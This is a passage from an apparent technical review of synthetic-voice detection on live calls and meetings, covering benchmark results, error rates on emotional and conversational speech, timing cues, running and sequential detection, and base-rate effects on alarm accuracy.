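| Genuine speech flagged, unedited meetings | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| Genuine speech flagged, edited meetings | 2.3% | 12.6% |
| Synthetic seconds found | 9% | 21% |
| Edited meetings where it missed the whole insert | 35 of 40 | 31 of 40 |

The low false alarm rates in unedited meetings are the most encouraging result here, because the conversations were real and the detectors had not been adjusted for them. But the rates come from only 40 minutes of audio, and a 1.7% false alarm rate would still wrongly flag about a minute of speech in an hour-long meeting.

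The detection results were poor. The wav2vec 2.0 detector found more than half of the insert in nine of the 40 meetings, but its average overlap across all 40 was 0.04. That works out to roughly 0.18 for those nine, so even then it must have flagged far more than the three synthetic seconds.

Roy attributes the failures to F5-TTS, a generator that wasn't in the detectors' training data. That probably explains much of the problem, since detectors do badly on unseen generators elsewhere. But the inserts were also much shorter than the synthetic turns in the stitched conversations, which were the kind of speech the detectors had trained on. The experiment changed the generator, the length and the recordings together, so it can't show how much each contributed. A test with 15-second F5-TTS inserts in the same meetings would help separate their effects.

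### Why one error rate per call makes no sense

An equal error rate (EER) requires every test item to be either genuine or synthetic, so a call that contains both has no correct label. If a tester labels the call "synthetic" because of three seconds of synthetic speech, a detector that wrongly flags a genuine participant is scored as correct. Roy still computed a per-file EER on his mixed conversations and got about 44%, close to guessing, although the same detector had an EER of 4% on short stretches of audio.

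Some collections can't be used to calculate a false alarm rate. For example, every test file in Half-Truth, a Chinese collection, is partly synthetic, so there are no genuine files that a detector could flag by mistake.

Scoring each short stretch separately solves this problem, but an EER can still mislead. In *Robust Localization of Partially Fake Speech*, Luong, Rimon and colleagues (2025) tested CFPRF, a system that labels every 20 milliseconds of a recording. It was trained on PartialSpoof, a collection of genuine recordings with synthetic segments spliced in.

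| Test set | EER | Threshold where the two error rates are equal |
|---|---|---|
| PartialSpoof | 7.6% | 0.09 |
| Half-Truth | 27.6% | 0.97 |
| LlamaPartialSpoof | 43.3% | 0.88 |

A threshold that suits PartialSpoof would be useless on the other datasets. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the system caught 99% of the synthetic stretches in Half-Truth, but about three quarters of the audio it flagged was genuine. The researchers recommend reporting results at a fixed threshold, including the share of flagged audio that is synthetic. They also found that training on more partly synthetic recordings improved the results, but adding wholly genuine or wholly synthetic ones often made them worse. This is a reason to be cautious about using a detector trained on complete clips to search a call.

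### Which generator made which part

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) go further in *Spoof Diarization*, finding the synthetic segments in a recording and grouping them by the system that generated them. This could help investigators show, for instance, that two fake participants came from the same tool, but it is less useful to someone deciding during a call whether to make a payment.

The usual measure, the Jaccard error rate, is one minus the overlap in time between predicted and actual segments, averaged over the generators. In *Clustering-Free End-to-End Spoof Diarization with Encoder-Decoder Attractors*, Jung, Kim and Kim (2026) reduced it on PartialSpoof from the previous best of 24.4% to 16.0%. Earlier systems needed the number of generators as input, but theirs estimates it, correctly 88% of the time. Its Jaccard error rate was 22% on generators unlike those in training.

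Part of the gain comes from a better pretrained speech model. With the same kind of model as the previous best system, the error was 19.6%. PartialSpoof also uses synthetic speech from the 2019 ASVspoof competition, and each recording has only one speaker. The harder task is to work out both who is speaking and which generator made the voice. Zhang and colleagues named it "spoof-speaker diarization" and left it for future work.

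### MsCADD and the missing live test

Ahmed, Janeja and Purushotham (2026), in *Multi-Speaker Conversational Audio Deepfake*, built a collection specifically for conversations, called MsCADD. They also sort conversational deepfakes by setting, by number of speakers and by how much of the speech is fake:

- One speaker's voice is partly or wholly synthetic, and everyone else is genuine.
- Several speakers have synthetic speech, but some of the conversation is genuine.
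- The entire conversation is synthetic.

If the reports are right, the lawyer's call in the Fideuram case belongs to the first group. The Arup meeting is close to the third, and a detector that received only the incoming audio would have had no real live speaker to compare the impostors with.

MsCADD covers only genuine and wholly synthetic conversations. It has 2,830 clips of 10 to 22 seconds, each with two speakers. The 1,148 genuine ones come from English conversation videos on YouTube. For the 1,682 synthetic ones, the team used two text-to-speech systems, VITS and the generator behind Google's NotebookLM, which can produce laughter and quick exchanges. The team then tested three detectors:

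| Detector | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| LFCC-LCNN | 7.2% | 46.6% |
| RawNet2 | 15.7% | 2.6% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 17.5% | 2.2% |

LFCC-LCNN, an older design, flagged nearly half of the genuine conversations. Its reported accuracy of 62% doesn't fit these rates, which imply about 77%, so its results need checking. The test is easy in several ways, so the other two detectors may be less usable than they look. The synthetic clips use only seven voices, and the team split the clips at random, so RawNet2 was probably trained and tested on the same voices and generators. The VITS conversations also have a pause of about half a second between turns and no overlapping speech, and a detector could learn to recognize these patterns instead of the synthetic voice.

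The larger limitation of MsCADD is that each clip has a single label covering all its speakers. The dataset therefore doesn't test whether a detector can pick out a synthetic voice diluted by genuine speech, tell the speakers apart (diarization), or avoid flagging a genuine participant by mistake. Ahmed and colleagues expect real attacks to alter only some of the speakers, and plan to add such conversations. *HoliAntiSpoof* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) introduced a separate dataset, DailyTalkEdit, which simulates edits to conversations and labels how each edit changes the meaning.

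There seems to be no published test of a synthetic-voice detector on live calls with several speakers, though developers may have run some privately. Antipov (2026), in *Ваш начальник* ("Your boss"), reports on a system that warns people about deepfakes during a video call, and vendors presumably try their products on real meetings. The closest published tests cover only parts of the problem. Xue and colleagues and the Microsoft team used real apps and phone lines but never more than two speakers, while Roy inserted the fakes into real meetings after they had ended.

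## Spontaneous and expressive speech

Most detectors have learned what genuine speech sounds like from recordings of people reading aloud, but people speak quite differently on calls. Much of the difference is in prosody, which is the rhythm, melody, loudness and stress of speech.

Lively prosody could help a synthetic voice pass as genuine or cause a detector to flag a real person. Most studies of emotional speech report only an equal error rate (EER), which doesn't separate the two errors.

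### Do detectors miss expressive synthetic speech?

An early collection, EmoFake (2024), used seven emotional voice conversion systems, which change the emotion in a recording but keep the speaker and the words. Mahapatra, Ulgen and colleagues introduced EmoSpoof-TTS, a collection made with text-to-speech, in *Can Emotion Fool Anti-spoofing?* (2025). They found that detectors struggled with it, more with some emotions than others, even after training on emotional speech. To address this, they trained a specialist model for each emotion and used an emotion recogniser to set the weight of each model.

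Both collections relied mainly on ESD, in which speakers act out the same sentences in five emotional states. Acted emotion may differ a good deal from the way a worried person talks on the phone, so *AffectDF* (Mahapatra, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added spontaneous speech from podcasts. Its collection has about 260 hours of audio and 21 kinds of attack, including text-to-speech, voice conversion and audio language models. The table shows five detectors' EERs on this collection after training on three different datasets.

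| Detector | Trained on ASVspoof 2019 | Trained on ASVspoof 5 | Trained on AffectDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 | 59.7% | 33.0% | 23.2% |
| AASIST | 56.4% | 18.0% | 36.9% |
| XLSR+SLS | 44.9% | 32.3% | 36.2% |
| XLSR-Mamba | 29.8% | 35.3% | 41.6% |
| ProSDD | 31.0% | 12.5% | 48.1% |

The best result, 12.5%, came from ProSDD, which learns natural prosody from genuine speech alone before it learns to classify (*ProSDD*, 2026). Training on emotional speech didn't reliably help. Two detectors did worse on AffectDF than they had after training on ASVspoof 2019, and all five had EERs of 43% or more on the ASVspoof 2019 test. This may be partly because the training portion has only four speakers and about 13 synthetic clips for each genuine one.

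Emotion probably explains fewer of these errors than unfamiliar generators do. Of the five detectors trained on ASVspoof 5, four had their highest EER on neutral clips, and all five had their lowest on surprised ones. AASIST's EER was 22% on neutral speech and 11% on surprised speech.

Comparing acted with spontaneous speech also gives mixed results. Mahapatra, Zhao and colleagues applied the same three generators to both kinds. Four of the five detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 did worse on the acted speech, while four of the five trained on ASVspoof 5 did worse on the spontaneous speech.

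In *Too Emotional to Be Fake?*, Chen and Koppisetti (2026), who work for the detection vendor Reality Defender, measured misses and false alarms separately. Their test, EmoShift, has 7,240 genuine and 9,720 synthetic clips. In half of the clips the speaker keeps one emotion throughout, and in the other half it changes, for example from neutral to angry. The synthetic clips copy the words and emotions of the genuine ones and were made with four text-to-speech systems that can change emotion within a clip.

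They tested seven detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019. They set each detector's threshold where its two error rates were equal on the stable clips, then kept that threshold for the changing clips. The table gives the range across the seven detectors, in percentage points.

| Source of the genuine speech | Change in miss rate | Change in false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| ESD (acted sentences) | −5.2 to +6.8 | −10.8 to +3.0 |
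| OMG-Emotion (online monologues) | +9.7 to +25.3 | −5.9 to +5.9 |
| IEMOCAP (two-person conversations) | −7.4 to −0.9 | −12.5 to +24.4 |
| MSP-Podcast (podcasts) | −3.3 to +1.4 | +0.4 to +10.5 |

On the online monologues, every detector missed more synthetic speech when the emotion changed. The particular emotions don't seem to explain this, because the changing clips also scored lower than stable clips with the same starting and ending emotions. But on IEMOCAP, every detector missed slightly less when the emotion changed. Chen and Koppisetti used three generators for the first two sources and a fourth for the other two, so the difference could be due to the generator or the speech.

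When the emotion changed on ESD, XLSR+SLS's miss rate at the old threshold rose by 6.8 points, but its EER rose by only 1.1 points because the scores of genuine and synthetic clips had both fallen. The EER alone would have hidden most of the problem for this detector.

### Do detectors flag expressive people?

The effect of emotion in genuine speech varied widely between detectors. When the emotion changed in the IEMOCAP clips, AASIST's false alarm rate rose by 24.4 points and RawNet2's by 18.6, while XLSR+SLS's fell by 12.5. AASIST and RawNet2 were most affected when the speaker became more agitated. This would be a problem in a detector meant to expose fake kidnapping calls, since a real relative in trouble would sound agitated too.

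However, most of the detectors were already nearly useless on this audio. Their EERs on IEMOCAP and MSP-Podcast were mostly above 50%, so they tended to rate the genuine speech as more synthetic than the synthetic speech. AASIST's was 86% on the podcasts. Chen and Koppisetti's test design may be partly responsible. They made each genuine clip in these two sets by joining two excerpts, whereas the generator produced each synthetic clip in one pass, and three detectors gave higher scores to windows containing a join. The changes in the table are more reliable than the overall error rates because the stable and changing genuine clips both have joins.

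Kwok and colleagues kept the synthetic speech the same and varied the genuine speech, a method they call bona fide cross-testing. They paired each of 164 generators with each of nine types of genuine speech, calculated an EER for every pair and averaged over the generators. If the average is higher for one type of genuine speech, the detector must be giving that speech scores closer to those of synthetic speech. These are some of the averages for their three detectors, which all use wav2vec 2.0:

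| Genuine speech | Conformer | TCM | SCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| News sentences read aloud (VCTK) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Audiobooks, clean recordings | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| Acted emotion | 7% | 7% | 4% |
| Meetings, headset microphones | 11% | 14% | 7% |
| Meetings, one distant microphone | 11% | 14% | 14% |
| Celebrity interviews (two collections) | 20%, 22% | 15%, 15% | 12%, 12% |

Acted emotion raised the EER by only one to three points over clean audiobooks, but meetings raised it by four to eleven. Recording conditions vary along with speaking style, and the interviews may be both fast-paced and recorded in noisy public places. The two rows for meetings partly separate these factors, because they cover the same meetings recorded with different kinds of microphone. Two detectors did equally badly with both kinds, so distance from the microphone can't explain their errors, and conversational style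 is a plausible cause.

Roy got a much more encouraging result on the same collection of real meetings, AMI, where two detectors flagged under 2% of genuine speech. Both findings can be right, because a detector with a high threshold raises few false alarms but misses a lot, and Roy's detectors missed most of the synthetic speech he inserted. His false alarm rates are also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 4.3% for the higher of the two.

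The datasets that researchers use to test detectors contain little expressive speech. Of the 31 in the current version of *AUDDT*, only three focus on emotional speech and one on vocal sounds such as laughter. That last dataset contains only genuine recordings, so it can reveal false alarms but not missed fakes. MsCADD's synthetic dialogues do include laughter. *AUDDT* suggests that the shortage of expressive speech can make detectors mistake natural expression for synthesis, but this is an inference from what the datasets lack.

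AUDDT shows that natural prosody does not protect against false alarms. A vocoder rebuilds the sound of a real recording but leaves the words, rhythm and intonation unchanged, so AUDDT counts the result as genuine. Its detector classified only 2% of these clips correctly in one dataset and 10% in another. It also flagged 82% of genuine recordings that had been through speech enhancement.

Some people may trigger far more false alarms than others. *The Affective Bridge* (2025) describes a method that uses emotion to adapt a detector's features. On the genuine speech in ASVspoof 2019, 26% of the speakers accounted for 49% of the adapted detector's errors, and even the least affected speakers had an error rate of about 10%. The problem didn't appear on two other datasets. If it did on a company's calls, the detector would keep flagging the same employees.

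### Why reading aloud ties style to the label

Suppose a training set has 100 genuine clips, 80 of them with lively intonation, and 100 synthetic clips from older generators, only 10 of them lively. Then 80 of the 90 lively clips (89%) are genuine, so the detector learns to treat liveliness as a sign of a human speaker. It will tend to miss speech from newer generators that can sound lively.

A detector can also make the opposite error and treat liveliness as a sign of synthesis. If all the genuine clips in its training data are calm reading and the synthetic ones come from a generator that laughs and sighs, it will flag a real person who laughs. The direction of the error depends on the training data, which may be one reason the experiments disagree.

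Matching the style of genuine and synthetic clips stops a detector from using style to tell them apart. With 80 lively clips in each class, a lively clip is equally likely to be genuine or synthetic. EmoShift's synthetic clips follow the words and emotions of genuine ones for this reason, and *Phoneme-Level Deepfake Detection Across Emotional Conditions Using Self-Supervised Embeddings* (2026) compares genuine and converted speech with the same transcripts and emotions. Both use matching to analyse or test detectors. AffectDF's training data is balanced across emotions, yet training on it gave poor results, so matched data probably also needs many more speakers and generators. It would need to cover hesitation and laughter as well as the usual emotion labels.

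### Timing as evidence

On a live call, the timing of replies might also reveal a synthetic caller. Across ten languages, the most common gap between speakers' turns is 0 to 200 milliseconds, according to research cited in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta et al., 2026). People also often talk over each other, and many of these overlaps are backchannels, short acknowledgements such as "uh-huh" that show attention without taking over the conversation.

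Popoca Moran and colleagues tested three speech agents that negotiate freight prices. Two were cascades, which chain separate models for recognising speech, composing replies and speaking them. The third used GPT-Live, an OpenAI model that can listen while it talks. A program played the same recorded lines to each agent and timed the replies as a listener would hear them. The median waits were 2.6 and 3.1 seconds for the cascades and 2.4 seconds for GPT-Live. Even when the agent didn't need a tool, the medians were 1.8 to 2.1 seconds, about ten times the usual gap between human speakers.

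A long pause before a reply will probably become a weaker clue. GPT-Live began its answer 0.8 seconds after the speaker finished, according to its own timestamps, and most of the remaining wait came from audio travelling through OpenAI's service. An agent can also cover a delay with a filler such as "one second". A genuine caller may also pause for two seconds to think, or because of a bad connection.

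The agents differed more clearly in how they handled backchannels. With default settings, the cascades stopped talking at almost every "uh-huh" or "ok", and often took it as an answer. When an "ok" was spoken over the agent, one cascade registered a deal in 3 of 15 calls and the other in 2 of 15, but GPT-Live did so in none. Agents that listen and talk at once could therefore remove a fairly obvious sign of automation. In a meeting, an agent must also work out when it is expected to reply, which *MP-Bench* (2026) tests.

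Nobody seems to have published a test of whether reply delay, interruptions, backchannels or overlap can reveal a synthetic caller. *Talking Turns* (2025) describes a model, trained on human phone calls, that predicts every 40 milliseconds what should happen next in the conversation. It is meant to judge how well AI systems time their turns, though a detector could perhaps use it to look for unnatural timing. *TurnNat* (2026) scores the naturalness of turn-taking, but it was tested on altered human dialogues, not on AI callers.

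In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) built the closest thing to a detector of conversational behaviour, though they deliberately excluded the timing of turns. They recorded people talking to nine speech systems, evened out the gaps between turns and removed many human dialogues that contained interruptions. They then trained a model to rate each dialogue on 18 features, including rhythm, fillers, emotional tone and excessive agreeableness, and to classify it as human or machine from those ratings. The model was right 96% of the time. It also classified 63 of 64 noisy telephone conversations as human, an encouraging sign that it would raise few false alarms on spontaneous speech. But many of the human dialogues came from existing collections while the machine dialogues were recorded in a studio, so differences in the recordings may have helped the model. The nine systems also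 date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to detect.

Researchers have studied the timing within one person's speech more directly. *Why Do You Say It Like That?* (2026) finds that pauses and other stretches without speech supplied on average 7% to 25% of the evidence a detector used, and that the share varied widely between generators. In *An Initial Study of Physiological Markers for Deepfake Speech Detection* (2026), Staněk, Frič and colleagues classified English recordings using 36 measurements of breathing, voice and timing. They call the results initial evidence that these measurements are useful. Call software that suppresses breaths or removes silences could destroy much of this evidence.

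Even a good timing test would catch only some impostors. With real-time voice conversion, a person decides when to speak, laugh or say "uh-huh", and the fastest systems add so little delay that it goes unnoticed in the normal gap between turns.

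## Deciding during the call

To work on a call, a clip detector has to score the audio repeatedly as it arrives. Each extra check may catch an impostor sooner, but it also adds another chance of a false alarm.

### From one clip to a running score

A running detector scores a window of $W$ seconds, moves forward by a step of $S$ seconds and scores again. Suppose it raises an alarm only after $k$ suspicious windows in a row, and takes $P$ seconds to process each one. Once a synthetic voice starts talking, the earliest possible alarm comes after

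$$T = W + (k-1)\,S + P$$

With two-second windows, a one-second step, five suspicious windows and 0.2 seconds of processing, the delay is 2 + 4 + 0.2 = 6.2 seconds. *Real-Time Streamable Generative Speech Restoration with Flow Matching* (2025), a paper on cleaning up speech, similarly splits delay into the part that would remain on infinitely fast hardware and the processing time. In this example, the first part is six seconds, so a faster computer would hardly help.

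The formula also counts only net speech, so if the caller talks 40% of the time, getting six seconds of speech takes about 15 seconds of conversation.

Processing time still matters on a small device. It is usually measured by the real-time factor, which is processing time divided by audio length. If the factor is above 1, the detector falls behind. Overlapping windows make the requirement stricter because the detector scores each second of speech several times. It keeps up only if $P$ is no longer than $S$.

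*Detecting Audio Deepfakes on the Edge* (Pascu, Oneata and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that checks audio files on the user's own computer. Its detector uses only the first seven of the 24 main layers of a wav2vec 2.0 model, with a very simple classifier added. This made the detector faster and more accurate, cutting its average equal error rate (EER) on six unfamiliar datasets from 16.9% to 8.4%. On one core of an ordinary laptop processor, it took 4.2 seconds to process five seconds of audio. On a call, its first verdict would therefore come after about nine seconds. It could keep up if it checked one five-second window after another, but not if it started a new window every second.

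The full 24-layer model took about nine seconds to process the same five seconds of audio. On a live call it would fall four seconds further behind with every window, and its result for the first minute would arrive 53 seconds after that minute ended. Detectors on servers rarely have this problem. Selvarajan and colleagues report 89 milliseconds per clip for the smaller version of ARCAS, although that is the vendor's own figure.

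### How little speech is enough?

Shorter windows save more time, but most detectors do worse on them. The EER of *RawTFNet* (2025), a small detector, was above 10% on clips shorter than two seconds and about 5% on clips of two to four seconds, the length it was trained on. *Fake-Mamba* (2025) reports an EER of 9.44% for its best variant on clips under three seconds.

Part of this loss comes from the mismatch with training. Shi, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Deepfake Detection at the First Greeting*, trained detectors on inputs of between half a second and two seconds, to try to catch a scammer who has said only "Hi". Their own design, S-MGAA, adds components that amplify faint traces and draw more evidence from the sound's frequencies, since such a short clip contains little evidence over time. The table gives EERs averaged over clean audio and five levels of simulated codec and packet-loss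 damage.

| Detector | 0.5 s | 1 s | 1.5 s | 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 | 21.4% | 4.4% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| AASIST | 5.9% | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| RawGAT-ST | 4.5% | 2.7% | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| S-MGAA | 3.4% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Lengthening the input from half a second to two seconds cut S-MGAA's errors by about 90%, a much larger reduction than switching from the next-best detector to S-MGAA gave at any one length. S-MGAA took about 0.2 seconds to process an input of either length, so the longer input adds 1.5 seconds of waiting but almost no computing time. Two seconds looks like the better choice unless an answer within the first second is essential.

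All of these figures are probably too optimistic for a real call because the test clips came from the same collections as the training clips, as in the group's packet-loss experiments.

Chinchmalatpure, Chinchmalatpure and Chavan (2026), in *Defense Against Synthetic Speech*, trained a small neural network on features from one-second segments of converted speech, which is closer to what an impostor would use in a conversation. The segments came from DEEP-VOICE, a collection of recordings of well-known people converted to sound like one another. Its makers separated each voice from the background, converted it and then put the original background back, so a detector can't simply look for missing noise. The team suggests raising an alarm when the average score over the last few seconds is too high, or when enough recent segments look suspicious. The published paper has unfilled placeholders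 where the test accuracy should be, so it provides no error rate. The recordings were also converted in advance, not during a call.

In *SENTRY*, Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) describe a detector designed to run inside phone-network equipment, using only simple whole-number arithmetic. It can log a call, challenge the caller or drop the call. They took 8,000 clips from each of two collections and split them into training and test sets. The detector's equal error rate was 1.25% on WaveFake, which contains speech rebuilt by six neural vocoders, and 5.05% on ASVspoof 2019 clips sent through a simulated narrowband phone line.

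Every generator in the SENTRY test also appeared in its training data. A second component, trained only on genuine speech, is supposed to catch unfamiliar generators, but its EER was 30% on the first collection and 43% on the second. The researchers argue that it may prove more useful with unseen generators, which they haven't tested. They also report that the classifier decides in 220 nanoseconds, excluding the time needed to collect the audio and extract its features. They didn't measure the time from the start of a call to the first verdict.

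### What real calls have shown

None of these groups tested on real calls, and even the Microsoft researchers' bank calls were role-played.

The best published evidence from ordinary calls concerns a slightly different problem, in which a speech agent phones someone and needs to know who or what has answered. In *FEND*, Kumar, Agrawal and Sachdeva (2026) labelled 1,000 randomly chosen calls from Observe.AI, which makes such agents. A person had answered 48.1% of them, voicemail 44.6%, an AI assistant screening calls for its owner 6.9%, and an automated menu or announcement 0.4%.

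Kumar and colleagues first looked for acoustic signs of the AI assistants. They required each measurement to give similar values for two collections of human speech, because a measurement that differs between them is probably detecting the recording conditions. Four of the five measurements failed this check. The fifth caught no synthetic speech when they allowed only 1% of people to be mislabelled as synthetic.

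Timing worked better. A simple model that used the gaps between words and the speed of speech caught 77% of the AI assistants while mislabelling 5% of people. The assistants talked without the pauses people take to think and breathe. But the comparison used only the 62 people (of 481) who said at least four words in their first turn, and the assistants all appear to be the same product.

The complete system combines this model with detectors for beeps, typical voicemail phrases and automated menus, and decides within 20 seconds. On the half of the calls kept for testing, it mislabelled 7 of 241 people (2.9%) as automated and recognised 16 of 35 AI assistants. On a separate public collection, its accuracy rose from 94.3% after five seconds to 98.2% after 15 and then stopped improving. Much of that gain probably came from analysing more of the voicemail greetings, so 15 seconds may not be the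 right wait for detecting a synthetic voice.

### Adding up the evidence

Instead of fixing the waiting time in advance, a detector can wait only as long as the evidence is unclear. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out the standard method in the 1940s. For each window, the detector calculates how much more likely its score would be if the speech were synthetic than if it were genuine, takes the logarithm and adds it to a running total:

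$$L_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \frac{P(\text{score}_i \mid \text{synthetic})}{P(\text{score}_i \mid \text{genuine})}$$

It raises an alarm when the total reaches an upper bound and accepts the speech as genuine when it falls to a lower one. The two bounds depend only on the error rates the user will accept. For a false alarm rate $\alpha$ of 0.001 and a miss rate $\beta$ of 0.1, they are

$$\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha} = \ln 900 \approx 6.80, \qquad \ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha} = \ln\frac{0.1}{0.999} \approx -2.30$$

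The alarm bound is much further from zero because the user tolerates far fewer false alarms than misses.

Suppose a mediocre detector flags 60% of synthetic windows and 5% of genuine ones. Each flagged window adds ln(0.60/0.05) = 2.48 to the total, and each unflagged one adds ln(0.40/0.95) = −0.86. If the detector flags all of the first five windows except the third, the total goes 2.48, 4.97, 4.10, 6.59 and 9.07, and the detector raises an alarm at the fifth window. If it flags none of the first three, the total falls to −2.59 and the detector accepts the speaker.

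By Wald's approximation, this test takes an average of about five windows to reach a decision when the voice is synthetic and about three when it is genuine. With back-to-back two-second windows, that is roughly ten and seven seconds of speech. Using this test, a detector that misclassifies about 40% of synthetic windows would miss only about 10% of synthetic speakers, with one false alarm per thousand genuine speakers.

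These rates hold only if the windows are independent, and overlapping windows are not, because they share audio. With two-second windows and a half-second step, a single cough can affect four or five windows in a row, and three flags are enough for an alarm in this example. The probability that a genuine speaker's first three windows are all flagged would be 0.05³, or one in 8,000, if the windows were independent, but 5%, or 400 times higher, if they always agreed.

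Back-to-back windows reduce the problem but don't solve it, because they still come from the same voice, microphone and connection. A detector that mistakes one person's compressed speech for synthesis will probably do so throughout the call, and the test will count each repeat as new evidence.

Wald's test also assumes that a speaker is either synthetic or genuine from start to finish. An impostor could play real recordings of his target until the test accepts him, then switch to synthetic speech. The detector can restart the test after each acceptance, but every restart adds another chance of a false alarm. If each test takes about seven seconds, an hour of genuine speech contains more than 500 tests. With a 0.1% false-alarm risk per test, the chance of at least one false alarm in that hour is about 40%.

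### How small error rates add up

The same problem affects any detector that checks repeatedly. If each check has a false alarm rate $f$ and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ checks is

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

If a detector has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging a genuine speaker on each check, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 checks is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. In a meeting with eight genuine participants, the chance of at least one false alarm is 7.7% if the detector checks each person once and 91% if it checks each person 30 times.

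Repeated checks on one person usually aren't independent. If a detector's errors cluster in a few people, the average caller's chance of triggering at least one false alarm in 30 checks is below 26%, but those few people trigger one on almost every call. The figure for eight participants is more reliable because their voices and microphones differ, though they may all use the same meeting app.

An hour of speech contains 1,800 back-to-back two-second windows. If the checks are independent and any flagged window triggers an alarm, the formula shows that keeping the false alarm rate for the whole hour at 1% requires a rate of about one in 180,000 per window. Of the benchmarks described so far, perhaps only ASVspoof 5 has enough genuine clips to measure a rate that low with any precision. This is a strong reason to require several suspicious windows before an alarm.

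### When most alarms are wrong

Even a detector with a low false alarm rate can be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm if synthetic voices are rare. Take 10,000 calls, of which one is synthetic, and a detector that catches 90% of synthetic calls and flags 1% of genuine ones. On average it raises 0.9 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so about one alarm in 112 is right. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of calls that are synthetic and $d$ is the share of those that the detector catches,

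$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

A company can raise this share by checking only the riskier calls. Suppose callers ask for a payment or a change of bank details in 100 of the 10,000 calls, and the synthetic call is among them. If the detector runs only on those 100, it raises about one false alarm instead of 100, and nearly half of its alarms are correct. The table shows this case and the effect of a lower false alarm rate, assuming 90% detection throughout.

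| Calls checked | Share synthetic | False alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 0.9% |
| All 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 8% |
| 100 payment requests | 1 in 100 | 1% | 1 | 48% |
| 100 payment requests | 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 90% |

Narrowing the checks a hundredfold helps much more than cutting the false alarm rate tenfold, and it doesn't require a better detector. But checking only calls with payment requests could miss some fraud, because the synthetic voice may not ask for money during the call. In the fake Singapore cabinet meeting, a supposed lawyer asked for the money separately afterwards. A company would therefore also need to check calls that introduce a secret project or a new contact, which are harder to pick out automatically.

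Actual rates of synthetic calls are hard to find. Reality Defender's *How real-time voice deepfake detection works in call centers* (2024) describes a large bank that used the vendor's detector on more than 1.7 million customer calls in the US and Latin America. The detector flagged about 960 calls as synthetic, or one in 1,800. Some of these may be false alarms, and the count leaves out any synthetic calls the detector missed.

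The bank's false alarm rate must have been far below 1%, unless staff removed false alarms before counting. A 1% rate would have produced about 17,000 false alarms, or 28 for each of the roughly 600 employees who received alerts. Even if all 960 alarms were false, the rate would have been only 0.06%. The figures don't show how many synthetic calls the bank missed by keeping false alarms this low.

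A correct alarm doesn't necessarily mean fraud either. Reality Defender notes that AI callers often act for legitimate customers. Nearly 7% of the calls that Kumar and colleagues labelled had reached an AI assistant, and a perfect synthetic-voice detector would have flagged them all. As AI assistants spread, more alarms will correctly identify a synthetic voice on a call that isn't fraudulent. An alarm is better used to trigger a check of the caller's identity than to end the call, and SENTRY's option to drop the call automatically looks premature.

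### Scoring the words instead of the voice

A detector can also look for signs of a scam in what the caller says. Vo, Dinh and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Warning Comes Too Late*, built StreamFraudNet, which does this directly from the audio, without transcribing it first. It divides the call into two-second pieces, scores them in windows of five, and combines the scores of all the windows so far. It gives its first output after ten seconds and updates it every two seconds. Its training labels mark each call as a scam or not, but don't mark the suspicious parts.

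The team tested it on 320 English conversations, half of them scams, and measured the area under the curve (AUC) after different lengths of audio. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen scam call scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Audio heard | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 s | 0.953 |
| 20 s | 0.984 |
| 40 s | 0.990 |
| 60 s | 0.996 |

Vo and colleagues generated all of these conversations, including the legitimate ones, from written dialogues with the same text-to-speech system. A perfect synthetic-voice detector would have flagged all 320, so StreamFraudNet must have relied on something other than whether a voice was synthetic. Its scores for individual windows suggest that it mostly reacts to certain words. In a call from a fake Social Security officer, windows that mentioned a suspended number or verifying identity scored above 0.95, but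 a window that worded the same claim differently scored 0.38. The opening of a harmless wrong-number call, in which the speakers exchange phone numbers, scored 0.71.

The AUCs make the results look much better than they are, because a scammer may not use the expected words. On a larger Mandarin collection, StreamFraudNet classified 71% of calls correctly and missed 39% of the scams.

StreamFraudNet also shows that fast processing doesn't mean early detection. On a server with a graphics processor, it processed conversations averaging 110 seconds in about 0.3 seconds, a real-time factor of 0.0025. But it needs ten seconds of audio before it can produce a score. The delay that matters starts when the caller makes the suspicious request, which might not be until the third minute. Vo and colleagues couldn't measure that delay because nobody had marked where the scam begins in each call.

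Detectors that score a caller's words fail in different cases from those that score the voice. A word-based detector can catch a human scammer and won't flag a call-centre worker whose accent the company has altered. But it may struggle to identify a fake chief financial officer discussing a confidential transfer, because real ones also discuss such transfers. A voice-based detector can catch that impostor in the first sentence, but will miss anyone who lies in their own voice.

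Some phone companies now analyse both the content of a call and the other person's voice and manner of speaking. The South Korean carrier KT launched such a service in November 2026, according to Edaily's *말투·목소리까지 분석해 보이스피싱 잡는다* (2026) ("Catching voice phishing by analysing even speech style and voice").

Combining a detector that analyses the voice with one that analyses the words can help a great deal when fakes are rare. Suppose each detector catches 90% of fraudulent calls made with a synthetic voice, flags 1% of ordinary calls, and makes its errors independently of the other. If the system raises an alarm only when both detectors flag a call, it catches 81% of those frauds and flags only 0.01% of ordinary calls. With one such fraud in 10,000 calls, about 45% of alarms would be correct, compared with 0.9% for either detector alone. Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since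 a bad line makes both the words and the voice harder to analyse. The system would also miss an impostor who avoids suspicious words.

### An acceptance test for a buyer

All of these calculations depend on error rates that benchmarks can't provide, so a buyer would do well to measure those rates on its own calls before relying on a detector.

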